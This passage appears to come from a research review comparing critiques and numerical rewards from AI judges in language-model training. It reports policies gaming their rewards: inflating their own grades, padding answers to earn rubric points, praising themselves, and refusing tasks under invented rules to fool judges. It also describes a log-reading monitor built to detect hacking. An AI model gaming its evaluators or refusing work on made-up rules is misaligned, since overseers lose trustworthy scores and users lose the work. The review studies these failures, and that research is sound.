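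The review method also used some numbers. Luo and colleagues used correctness to choose the pairs of answers for the first stage and GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which reviews counted as praise. The judge had the correct final answer, which probably made both its words and its scores more reliable than they would be for an essay. No policy trained on reviews and rewards together, so the experiment can't show whether crowding out occurs. It does suggest that even vague words can replace a reward with little or no loss of accuracy.

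### Training a model to write critiques

A model can also learn from critiques by learning to write them. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) gave a model questions with answers that were often wrong, and trained it to reproduce GPT-4o's critiques of those answers. In the tests, the model answered questions without writing critiques.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 50,000 critiques raised its average score on six maths tests from 37.4% to 48.6%. The same model scored 36.8% after fine-tuning on GPT-4o's own answers and 38.2% after fine-tuning on answers that GPT-4o had approved. The quality of the critiques also mattered. A version of the model specialised in maths reached 57.1% with critiques from GPT-4o and 52.0% with critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini.

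When Luo and colleagues tried critique fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-5-nano's vague reviews, average accuracy on their maths tests fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. The most likely reason is that the reviews lacked detail. A model that learns to write critiques that work through a solution also practises the mathematics, whereas it can learn to write "unclear and incomplete" without learning how to solve anything. The short reviews may also have made the model less likely to write full solutions. Neither experiment trained on a score, so a policy can fail to learn from words even when no score accompanies them.

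### Critiques for the revision, rewards for the update

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, studied what happens when rewards no longer improve a model. After GRPO training, Qwen2.5-7B still failed 29% of the training problems on all four attempts. The researchers gave it three kinds of feedback on these failures and asked it to try again.

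| Feedback on the failed answer | Problems then solved |
|---|---|
| It is incorrect | 7.1% |
| It is incorrect, and the right final answer is given | 6.9% |
| A step-by-step critique | 55.4% |

A bare verdict contains about as much information as a reward of 0, so most of the improvement in the last row must come from what the critique says. The correct final answer gave the model no extra help, presumably because it didn't show how to solve the problem.

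Zhang and colleagues built a training method, Critique-GRPO, on this result. The policy answers a problem several times, and a critic checks each answer step by step and ends with a verdict, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. If at least one answer is right, training continues much as in GRPO. If all of them are wrong, GRPO would have no training signal, so the policy reads the critiques and revises its answers, and the program adds some of the revisions to the group, choosing correct ones first. The rewards then determine which answers become more likely, and the update treats a revision as if the policy had written it without seeing a critique. Policy shaping, a final adjustment, gives extra weight to the words in a revision that the policy would have been unlikely to write unaided.

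Qwen2.5-7B averaged 32.0% accuracy on eight tests of maths, science and general knowledge before training, 42.7% after training with the better of two methods that used only rewards, and 47.1% after training with Critique-GRPO. Qwen3-8B, a newer model, averaged 53.2%, 64.5% and 68.3% respectively. It did almost as well (68.1%) when it wrote its own critiques.

To see which parts of the method mattered, Zhang and colleagues added them to GRPO one at a time.

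| Version, each adding to the one above | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.2% |
| No penalty for drifting from the starting model | 42.7% |
| One revision made with a critique, chosen at random | 43.3% |
| Preference for correct revisions | 44.0% |
| Policy shaping | 47.1% |

Critiques seem to add only 0.6 points here, and that gain depends on AMC23, a competition test of 40 questions, where accuracy rose from 40.0% to 52.5%. On the other seven tests, the average fell by about a point. Policy shaping appears to matter most, but about two thirds of its gain also comes from AMC23, where the policy got seven more questions right. Shaping also acts on the revisions, so part of its benefit may come from the critiques that made those revisions possible.

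Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that better isolates the words, keeping the full method but replacing the critique with a bare verdict. Accuracy fell from 47.1% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 68.3% to 66.0% for Qwen3-8B, so the content of the critiques added a little over two points. The rest of the advantage over reward-only training came from other parts of the method, including the chance to revise.

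Their results also include conditions resembling three of Butler's groups. Critique fine-tuning, which used only words, brought Qwen2.5-7B to 34.8%, compared with 42.7% for rewards alone and 47.1% for both. The gap between words alone and both can't be attributed to the reward, because the model trained only on words learned to write critiques of a fixed set of answers, while the one trained on both kept revising its own answers as it improved.

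### How a critique can improve the first answer

In the experiment described earlier, Song and colleagues found that a policy that read a critique between two attempts got better at the second attempt but hardly at the first. They tried two remedies on Llama-3.1-8B, with critiques from a much larger Qwen model.

Like Scheurer's method, the first remedy trains the policy to give its second answer in response to the original prompt, but it also uses the reward to decide how strongly. A second answer becomes more likely if it scores above the average first answer and less likely if it scores below. The second remedy keeps the ordinary rewards and also trains the policy to predict the critique of each answer, as in critique fine-tuning.

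| Task | Reward only | Reward, critique in the prompt | Reward, learning from second answers | Reward, predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Stories (out of 10) | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

All these figures are for first answers, written without a critique. Both remedies helped a great deal with the puzzles and modestly with maths. An AI judge marked the stories, so some of the improvement there may come from matching the judge's preferences. In a further test on logic puzzles and maths, Song and colleagues replaced the critique with a one-sentence verdict of correct or incorrect. Learning from second answers then worked less well, which confirms that the critique's words contributed something beyond the verdict.

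Predicting critiques helped Song and colleagues' model (last column), whereas Luo and colleagues' model collapsed to 9.1%. Perhaps the rewards kept Song and colleagues' model practising at solving problems. If so, the rewards made the critiques more useful. But these critiques were also far more detailed than GPT-5-nano's reviews, and Song and colleagues did not train a policy to predict critiques without a reward, so the effect of the rewards is hard to separate from the effect of the detail.

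Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, use predicted critiques in a different setting, where policies control simulated cars and robot arms. Such policies often learn from a few expert demonstrations and many poor ones, with a number for how far to trust each. Yang and colleagues instead label every action with a short text about the task's progress, whether the action is good and how to correct the movement. A language model learns to predict these labels. Training then penalises the policy when its action makes the label for the expert's action less likely. For example, if an arm reached for the wrong block, "moving towards the first block" would become an unlikely description.

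On eight tasks, the method did better than earlier ones that rely on numerical weights or rewards. Yang and colleagues also report that it needs both the structured labels and the penalty based on them. These results don't show that language is always the better format, because hand-written rules produce the labels from measurements such as the distance to an object, and this may add knowledge about each task that competing methods lacked. The policies also learned well from labels that each included a verdict on the action, which is a kind of grade in words.

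### A separate correction for each word

A critique is most useful if the policy can tell which part of its answer the words refer to. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, get this information from the policy itself. The policy writes an answer and receives feedback, such as an error message from a program that failed. The same model then goes over the answer again with the feedback in its prompt. It doesn't write anything new, but at each point it calculates how likely it would now be to choose each possible next token. The advantage of a token is

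advantage = log(probability with the feedback / probability without it)

In one of their examples, the policy wrote a program to list the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The probabilities changed mainly in the code that sets the end of the list, so the update changed little else.

Cursor's written hints rely on the same idea. If a hint about cold lowered the probability of "refrigerator" in the bread answer from 0.60 to 0.06, that word's advantage would be log(0.1), or about −2.3. The words about starch would have advantages close to zero, whereas GRPO would give every word the same advantage.

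Hübotter and colleagues tested the method on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, with Qwen3-8B. Accuracy was 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after self-distillation. Fine-tuning the model on successful answers it had written with feedback in its prompt, a method close to Scheurer's, reached 42.7%. They also tried averaging each answer's token advantages into one number. The resulting policy did worse than the one trained on separate advantages but better than the one trained with GRPO. A single number can therefore be a good training signal if it comes from detailed feedback.

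As with Luo and colleagues' method, the policy learned from more than words. Besides error messages, the feedback included one of the policy's own correct solutions to the same problem, if it had found one, as judged by a pass-or-fail test. In somewhat shorter runs, accuracy was 39.9% with only error messages, 42.6% with only correct solutions and 48.3% with both. Error messages alone were thus no better than GRPO.

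Words were more valuable on problems that the policy could not yet solve, where every reward is zero. Hübotter and colleagues chose nine problems that Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of solving even once in 64 attempts, keeping only those that at least one of their methods eventually solved. They trained the model on one problem at a time. Within 2,750 attempts, self-distillation found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated attempts without training. A model that read the feedback in a long conversation, with no change to its weights, succeeded in 35.6%. Until the first success, self-distillation had only the error messages to learn from, so a policy can learn something useful from words before it has earned any reward.

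The benefit of self-distillation depends on how well a model understands the feedback. It beat GRPO by a wide margin on the larger models Hübotter and colleagues tried, but only slightly on the smallest Qwen3 model. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older small model, it did worse than GRPO.

### Has a reward ever made the words less useful?

In one of these experiments, perhaps. Hübotter and colleagues also trained policies on a mixture of the two signals:

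combined advantage = 0.9 × (GRPO advantage) + 0.1 × (self-distillation advantage)

The mixture did slightly worse than self-distillation alone with Qwen3-8B, but clearly better with the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The researchers suggest that the reward steadies a weak model's training because such a model judges its own answers unreliably, even with feedback. They suggest the reward can be "actively harmful" for a strong model.

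This experiment is the closest one here to Butler's comparison between comments alone and comments with a grade. The number could also plausibly do harm, even though it isn't part of the policy's input. Suppose the bread answer gets a below-average reward. The feedback lowers the probability of "refrigerator" and leaves the explanation of starch alone, but the reward makes the whole answer less likely, including the correct explanation. That would count as crowding out, but it would happen because the reward applies to the whole answer, not because of a loss of interest or attention.

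However, the evidence for this is thin. The loss was small, and each result comes from only three training runs. More importantly, the mixture added a reward but also cut the weight on the feedback from 1 to 0.1, as if a teacher had added a grade and shortened the comment at the same time. The policy may have learned less from the words because they were given less weight, although the feedback didn't necessarily lose nine tenths of its influence, since the two advantages are on different scales. Hübotter and colleagues also measured overall accuracy, not whether the policy stopped making the errors identified in the feedback.

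The other experiments can't rule out a similar loss. Zhang and colleagues and Song and colleagues show that policies can learn more from words and a reward together than from a reward alone, often much more. Critiques can therefore still help when there is a reward, but the reward could take away part of their benefit. Testing this would require using the same critiques in the same way without a reward, which is difficult when the reward is also used to choose which revisions the policy should learn from.

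Self-distillation doesn't have this difficulty, because it can update a policy without a reward. A researcher could keep the feedback at full strength, add the reward at several strengths, and count how often the policy repeats an error named in the feedback. The researcher should also use pass-or-fail tests to select the same example solutions in every run, so that the runs differ only in the reward's contribution to the update.

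## Does training on an AI judge's score improve the score more than the work?

Training on an AI judge's score usually raises the score more than it improves the work. Some policies do get better at the task, but in several experiments the score kept rising while the work got worse. In the experiments below, the policy learned only from numbers, even when the judge had also written out its reasons. These policies are therefore closer to Butler's pupils who got only grades than to those who got both grades and comments.

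### How a judge's opinion becomes a number

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts and hold conversations, using judgments from Google's PaLM 2. In the standard version, the judge read a post with two summaries and answered "1" or "2" to say which was better. The researchers recorded the probabilities the judge gave to the two digits, rather than just its choice, so a close call might count as 0.6 against 0.4. They also asked about every pair twice, swapping the summaries the second time, and averaged the results. Averaging mattered because the smallest PaLM 2 picked the same position both times in 56% of pairs, and the largest did so in 18%. They then trained a reward model on the averaged labels.

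In a more direct version, the judge rated a single answer from 1 to 10, and the rating itself became the reward. Again the researchers used the probabilities:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the judge would give the bread answer a 7 with probability 0.6, an 8 with 0.3 and a 6 with 0.1, the score is 4.2 + 2.4 + 0.6 = 7.2, which a program rescales to lie between −1 and 1. The judge's prompt ended with the word "SCORE:", so this judge wrote no critique.

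Human raters preferred summaries from the model trained this way over the starting model's 74% of the time, or 65% after adjusting for length. In helpful conversations, they preferred the trained model 66% of the time, even though the judge was the same model as the starting one. Training on a score alone can therefore produce work that people prefer.

However, Lee and colleagues used more than the reward to choose the final version of each policy. They saved several high-scoring versions, asked another model to compare their answers with the starting model's, and read about a dozen outputs before choosing one. This would tend to exclude over-optimized versions. The trained policies had also begun adding stray full stops and spaces to their summaries, possibly as a form of reward hacking, and the researchers deleted these.

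### A policy that grades itself

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) removed the separate judge and let the model being trained set its own reward. Wireheading means tampering with the measurement of a reward instead of doing the task it rewards. Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B under three conditions.

| Condition | Does the policy grade its answer? | What sets the reward? |
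|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside check |
| Grade ignored | Yes | An outside check |
| Grade rewarded | Yes | The policy's own grade |

The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. For summaries, "accuracy" meant overlap with the wording of a reference summary, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

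A policy that grades its own summaries should learn to inflate the grades, because it can always award the highest grade, 1. If an honest grade would be at most r, awarding a 1 earns at least 1 − r more. A policy whose summaries deserve 0.2 therefore gains 0.8 without writing better ones. Africa and Ting prove that this advantage persists over a long series of tasks, because a policy that always awards itself a 1 earns the largest possible total.

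On summarisation, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 when its own grade was the reward, but its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for the control policy. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it had no effect on the reward. Inflation was lower on film reviews, at about 0.20 when the grade set the reward. When the grade had no effect, inflation was close to zero or negative on both film reviews and arithmetic.

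Comparing the two self-grading conditions isolates the effect of linking reward to the grade. In both, the model followed the same prompt and gave an answer and then a grade, so a general tendency to overrate its own answers should have appeared in both. The extra 0.37 of inflation on summaries must come from what the reward depended on. The 0.55 is harder to interpret because even a good summary may share few words with the reference, so a policy that grades a decent summary 0.7 may just be using a different scale.

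The drop in accuracy is less clear evidence, because when the policy was rewarded for the grade, it was no longer rewarded for accuracy. It may have written poor summaries because nothing in its training favoured good ones. Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a policy can learn to do both. A fourth condition, with a reward that averaged the grade and the outside check, would show whether the chance to inflate grades makes a policy less accurate even when accuracy is still rewarded.

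This is an extreme case, since the policy could raise its reward just by writing a higher number. In ordinary RLAIF, a separate judge gives the score, so the policy can only affect the score by changing its answer. Even the small model that graded its own stories in Ye and Benton's experiment improved for a while before it got worse. Nobody in Africa and Ting's experiment wrote a critique, so the number could not have distracted from one.

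### Rubrics and easy marks

Judges increasingly score answers with a rubric, a list of criteria written for a particular prompt. Lambert describes this as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks that have no simple way to check an answer. The judge marks whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is usually the share of the available points that the answer earns.

A rubric gives more guidance than a bare request for a score, but adding up its points creates a problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a reminder to drink water can earn as many points as a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care. The reminder is far easier to produce, so a policy can gain more by learning to add reminders than by learning to make better decisions. The paper tested this without training anything, by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases.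 Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward considerably, while mentioning only the general topic did not raise it.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) follows Qwen2.5-7B as it trains on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three much more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers by the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

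Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated how much of that new credit all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak judge, the reward climbed steeply while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. On HealthBench, the separate test of health advice, the medical policy trained with the weak judge improved for 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. The stronger judge's score thus matched the quality of the work much more closely.

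Both judges had to explain every verdict, but they still wrongly gave credit when an answer met only half of a criterion, implied something the criterion required it to state, or was merely on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many such errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same.

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare medical answers from the policy trained with the strong judge against answers from the untrained model. The panel picked the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but picked the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and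 2.91 for conciseness.

The likely reason is that about 90% of the points rewarded an answer for including something, and fewer than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. Listing facts an answer should mention is easier than listing every way it might mislead. But this explanation rests on correlations, and no human readers compared the two sets of answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how far the policy had absorbed the rubric. They had it write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated how much less likely it would be to write those answers without the rubric. A smaller difference means that the policy already tends to write what the rubric requires. With the weak judge, the difference shrank until about the middle of training and then levelled off or grew, while the reward kept rising. So the score kept improving after the policy had stopped learning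 what the rubric required. The policy wasn't given the rubric during training, so the score can't have crowded out the rubric's words, although the pattern looks similar.

### Making a bias visible

In ordinary training, nobody can directly see how much of a judge's score reflects quality and how much reflects bias or noise. Wang and colleagues, who wrote the score as the sum of these three parts, made one bias visible by using two judges. The first scored answers in the usual way. The second only checked for a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and added a bonus if it found one:

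reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

Wang and colleagues used the ordinary score as the measure of quality, although it had biases and noise of its own. They tested four features on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering medical questions. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the reward had diverged from the ordinary score and the feature was common in high-scoring answers. Because which step this is depends on the exact thresholds, they tried 12 combinations and took the most frequent result.

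Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The last column gives the result on a separate test of the same kind of task. Without a bonus, training raised that result from 31.7 to 33.3 for instructions and from 42.8 to 47.4 for medicine.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
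| Instructions | A certain layout | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Medicine | Good wishes | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Medicine | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

All six policies did worse than those trained without a bonus, but two still ended slightly better than they started. Hacking and real learning can happen in the same run, as they did with Mistral's arithmetic.

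The odds ratio explains much of the timing. It compares how common a feature was in good and in poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. On both tasks, the higher the ratio, the earlier the hacking began. Training reinforces a feature that tends to occur in good answers along with the answers themselves, just as GRPO reinforced the padding in the best of the four bread answers. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so training took longer to reinforce it.

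How quickly a policy then exploited a bias depended on how hard the feature was to produce. When asked directly, the model included the right words every time and praised itself in 95% of attempts, but produced the required layout in only 66%. The layout also spread much more slowly once hacking had begun.

A trainer would normally see only the combined reward, so Wang and colleagues built an agent that looks for hacking in the training logs, which contain the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores. It compares early answers with late ones, which can reveal a steady increase in answers that praise themselves, even though a single such answer may look unremarkable. It then guesses what has changed, measures it, and narrows down when the change began. Across the six hacked runs, its best version's estimates of when the hacking began were off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them in a single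 run. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed the hacking completely in three runs, and access to the score didn't help them.

Policies can also raise their scores by praising their own answers when no one has added a bonus for it. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a judge using a rubric gave answers that claimed to be correct an average score of 0.83. The average fell to 0.42 when a judge regraded the same answers with instructions to quote evidence for each point and not to give credit for such claims alone.

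### Which weakness will a policy find first?

A judge may have many weaknesses that a policy never discovers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that two things determine which one it exploits first, namely how often the policy already produces a certain kind of bad answer and how often the judge accepts it. They multiply the two to get the weakness's exposure, or the number of undeserved rewards it should earn at each step:

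exposure = answers per step × share of such answers × share the judge accepts

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. 4% of them state that they are correct without showing any work, and the judge accepts 30% of these. The exposure, meaning the expected number of such answers accepted per step, is 256 × 0.04 × 0.3, or about 3.1. The judge accepts 80% of another kind of empty answer, but that kind makes up only 1% of the policy's output, so its exposure is about 2.0. The policy should exploit the first weakness sooner, even though the judge is worse at catching the second.

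Lyu and colleagues tested this with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on maths problems. They measured how seven judges responded to 14 kinds of empty or misleading answer, recorded their predictions, and then trained the model with a judge's verdict as its only reward. The model exploited a weakness in the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The kind of answer it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12. That kind was the one that fooled the judge most often in only 6 of those runs, and the one the model had produced most often in only 2.

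A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a 97.9% accurate judge in all three runs, but a 93.3% accurate judge in only one. The more accurate judge was also more likely to accept the empty answers.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which follows from how GRPO compares answers. In a group of eight, an accepted answer has an advantage of

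√(7 × (1 − q) / (8 × q))

where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts 20% of answers, as it might on hard problems, the advantage is about 1.9. If it accepts 64%, the advantage is 0.7. An undeserved pass therefore has a much larger effect on the policy when most honest attempts fail.

The prediction applies only to the first weakness. In some runs, the model later switched to a second one that fooled the judge more often. The original model gave only 19 answers of the 14 kinds in 174,760 attempts, so Lyu and colleagues added examples to its training data before the reinforcement learning. Three runs without these examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Newer judges have fewer of these particular weaknesses. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 sample answers on at most 1.5% of the problems, which left so little to exploit that the researchers didn't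 train against it.

### Is this just ordinary reward hacking?

This problem may have little to do with critiques, because policies exploit numerical rewards with or without written feedback. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes experiments that Leo Gao and colleagues published in 2023, using reward models that output only a number. As training moved the policy further from its starting point, the score from the reward model used in training diverged from the score of a reference model that was not used in training. Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same divergence with judges that explained every verdict.

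The objection is correct that these experiments show over-optimization but don't show crowding out, since none of them included a policy trained on critiques alone. A judge's written reasons could still affect the policy, however, by changing the score.

### Do written reasons make a score harder to exploit?

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold" judge, whose scores from 0 to 9 counted as the truth. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. Some of these small judges gave a score immediately, while others were also trained on the gold judge's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The researchers then trained three policies on the small judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps.

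Almost all the policies ended up with nearly perfect scores from the judge that trained them. The gold judge's scores for their answers depended on which kind of judge had trained them. In the table, agreement measures how closely a small judge matched the gold judge before policy training, with 100 as a perfect match.

| Small judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores late in training |
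|---|---|---|
| Score only, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | Fell |
| Score only, with a rubric, 14 billion | 89.7 | Fell |
| Reasoning first, 4 billion | 85.9 | Rose |
| Reasoning first, 8 billion | 89.3 | Rose |

Agreement with the gold judge can't explain this pattern, because the 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned agreed with it less than either of the judges that only scored. A larger score-only judge delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it. Hacking was more severe with judges that wrote about 40 tokens of reasoning than with those that wrote 200, and the best results came from judges that wrote nearly 1,000.

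The answers were too poor for this to be a strong case for written reasons. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from one of the most successful policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found the same trick throughout. The policy refused the task, invented a rule that forbade it, and praised its own refusal. The gold judge gave such answers high marks, even after the researchers changed its instructions to warn against the trick. The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred this small policy's answers to a baseline model's about 90% of the time on a public test of creative writing. That placed the policy above Gemini 2.5.

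The gold judge's scores therefore rose partly because the policy had learned to deceive a more capable judge, possibly because the small judges had copied the gold judge's blind spots along with its reasoning. Small judges that learned to reason by trial and error, without seeing the gold judge's reasoning, led to the same falling scores as judges that only scored, so writing reasons was not enough to prevent the fall. Liu and colleagues did not have people rate the policies, so it isn't clear which kind of judge led to better answers at its best point, before the hacking began.

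Two other comparisons give mixed results. *Echo-N1* (2025) trained models for empathetic conversation. A reward model that output only a number led to severe reward hacking, while one that wrote an evaluation gave stable training. But the two were different models, so the writing may not explain the difference. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that the model being trained learned to draw a maths judge's attention away from the assigned problem. The judge, which reasoned in words, then gave perfect scores to failed solutions, and accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. But when the reward was calculated differently, training with such a judge beat training on known correct answers in competition mathematics.

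The best evidence from human readers is an early comparison by Lee and colleagues. They trained two summarisation policies, one on labels from a judge that only chose the better summary, and the other on labels from a judge that first explained its choice. People preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length. But the second judge also had more detailed instructions, which alone raised its agreement with human choices from 76.1% to 77.4%. The explanations added only another 0.6 points, so they may have contributed little to the better summaries.

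## What do critics and reward models learn from comments, scores or both?

Developers can train a reward model on written critiques, scores or both. These options resemble Butler's three kinds of feedback, except that the learner marks the work instead of writing it. Ye and Benton tried all three on reward models for short stories, so their experiment is closer to Butler's design than the other experiments with language models are.

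### Teaching a reward model to mark stories

The expert was Claude Opus 4.1, which wrote a critique of each story before scoring it. When it marked the same story again, its score typically changed by 4 or 5 points. The policy, Qwen3-8B, wrote stories of about 1,000 words. The reward model was also based on Qwen3-8B, and it passed only its scores to the policy.

Ye and Benton trained in rounds to use as little of the expert's time as possible, because it stood in for a person who couldn't read 100,000 stories. The expert marked a batch of stories, the reward model learned from its responses, and the policy trained against the reward model for several hundred steps. The expert then marked a batch of the policy's new stories, and the reward model learned from those too. Reward models from later rounds could take a policy all the way to the best result, but one that had learned only from the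 untrained policy's stories couldn't.

They measured success by the share of the possible gain that a method recovered:

recovered gain = (expert's score after training − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

The best score comes from training directly on the expert's scores, which gained 39 points. A method that gained 31 points would recover 31/39 of that, or about 80%. The expert, Opus 4.1, supplied every score in this formula, so the result reflects how highly Opus 4.1 rated the stories, and human readers might have disagreed.

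| What the reward model learned from | Stories marked at the start | Stories marked per later round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique and score | 20,000 | 10,000 | About 100% recovered |
| Critique and score | 3,000 | 1,500 | About 80% recovered |
| Critique alone | 3,000 | 1,500 | About 80% recovered |
| Score alone | 20,000 | 10,000 | Over-optimized within 200 steps in every round |

With the large batches of critiques and scores, the reward model learned to reproduce the expert's whole response. To leave out the expert's score, Ye and Benton instead put the expert's critique into the reward model's prompt and had it write its own evaluation of the story, ending in its own score. They threw away any evaluation that mentioned the expert's critique, then trained the reward model to write the rest without the critique in its prompt. In a parallel version, the prompt also contained the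 expert's deliberation and score.

These two versions are the closest match to Butler's comparison between comments alone and comments with a grade. Her pupils did much worse when they also got a grade. The reward model did equally well with and without the score, so there is no sign here that the score made the comments less useful. The score didn't help either, perhaps because a critique that lists clichés and a muddled ending already implies a fairly low mark.

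The reward model trained on scores alone was much easier to exploit, although it had more than six times as many marked stories as the one trained on critiques alone. It predicted the expert's score directly, without writing anything. After each new batch, its scores agreed with the expert's again, but they soon diverged as the policy changed. With the same amount of data, the reward model trained on both critiques and scores recovered the whole gain.

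### How much can one experiment settle?

Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and they stopped the runs with and without the expert's score when training became unstable. They could easily have missed it if the score made the critiques slightly less useful. They also tested a harder task, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in AI alignment and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. Learning from the expert's full responses again recovered the whole gain, but they tested critiques alone and scores alone only on the stories.

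The failure of the score-only version is harder to interpret because its training contained no critiques and it also couldn't reason in words before giving a score. Either difference could have made it easy to exploit. A fairer comparison would use a reward model that still writes an evaluation but learns only from the expert's scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues had trained small judges in roughly this way, by trial and error, and the policies trained on their scores eventually got worse, as did those trained with judges that wrote nothing. This suggests that the content of the critiques matters, not just the chance to write before scoring, but the evidence comes from a different experiment with different tasks.

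The critiques may also have been unusually easy to turn into scores. The expert was told that it would have to base a score on its critique, and a critique written for that purpose probably weighs good and bad points more carefully than an editor's ordinary comments. A test with critics who don't expect to give a score would show whether this matters.

Most importantly, the policy never read the critiques. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn from critiques with or without scores, but not whether a policy that reads both critiques and scores would neglect the critiques.

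Ye and Benton also tried putting the expert's feedback in the reward model's prompt without changing its weights. For the stories, they either had a strong model write a rubric from ten graded examples or showed the reward model a few of the expert's responses. These methods used far fewer marked stories, but the best of them recovered only about 35% of the gain. Training on a small number of responses at first made the reward model agree less with the expert. The model needed thousands of examples, or repeated passes over them, before it improved.

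### Does practice at judging improve a critic's advice?

A reward model only has to produce a good score, but a critic also has to give useful advice. If scores crowd out words, training a critic to judge more accurately might make its advice worse.

Xi and colleagues found the opposite with their maths critics. Critics rewarded only for the solver's revised answers became either too cautious or too eager to suggest changes. Each got better at recognising either right or wrong answers, but worse at recognising the other kind.

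Their remedy was to train the critic in two stages. In the first, they rewarded it only for correctly judging whether the original answer was right. In the second, they also rewarded it if the revised answer was right. During this stage, a smaller reward for judgment and a penalty for changing too much kept it from losing what it had learned. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B on a standard maths test. "Judgment" is how often the critic was right about the original answer.

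| How the critic learned | Judgment | Solver's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (No critic) | – | 36.9% |
| Copying example critiques | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| Then rewards for judgment only | 78.7% | 45.9% |
| Then rewards for judgment and revision, in one stage | 79.7% | 47.6% |
| Then both stages | 82.8% | 48.6% |

A verdict of right or wrong is the simplest score, and rewarding the critic for correct verdicts helped the solver. This is partly because a critic that recognises a right answer won't tell the solver to change it. But Xi and colleagues also ran a test in which an outside check told the solver which answers were wrong, so the critic only had to give advice. Their critic still helped more than critics trained in other ways. Practice at judging seems to have improved the advice itself, possibly because a critic has to find a mistake before it can explain how to fix it.

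The versions differ by only a few points, and maths is a favourable case because there is a definite answer to judge. It is less clear that a critic must understand what is wrong with a story to learn to predict whether it deserves 62 or 67.

### Learning to write the critique before the score

In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one model to do both jobs on a wider range of tasks, including conversation, coding and safety. They began with pairs of answers in which the better one was known from people's preferences or, in maths, from the correct solution. Llama-3.1-70B wrote ten critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers kept a pair only if the better answer had the higher average score, then had the model summarise its critiques or pick the best ones.

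The model next learned to write these critiques and to predict a reward after reading its own critique. The training combined two losses, which are measures of error that training tries to reduce:

total loss = λ × critique loss + (1 − λ) × reward loss

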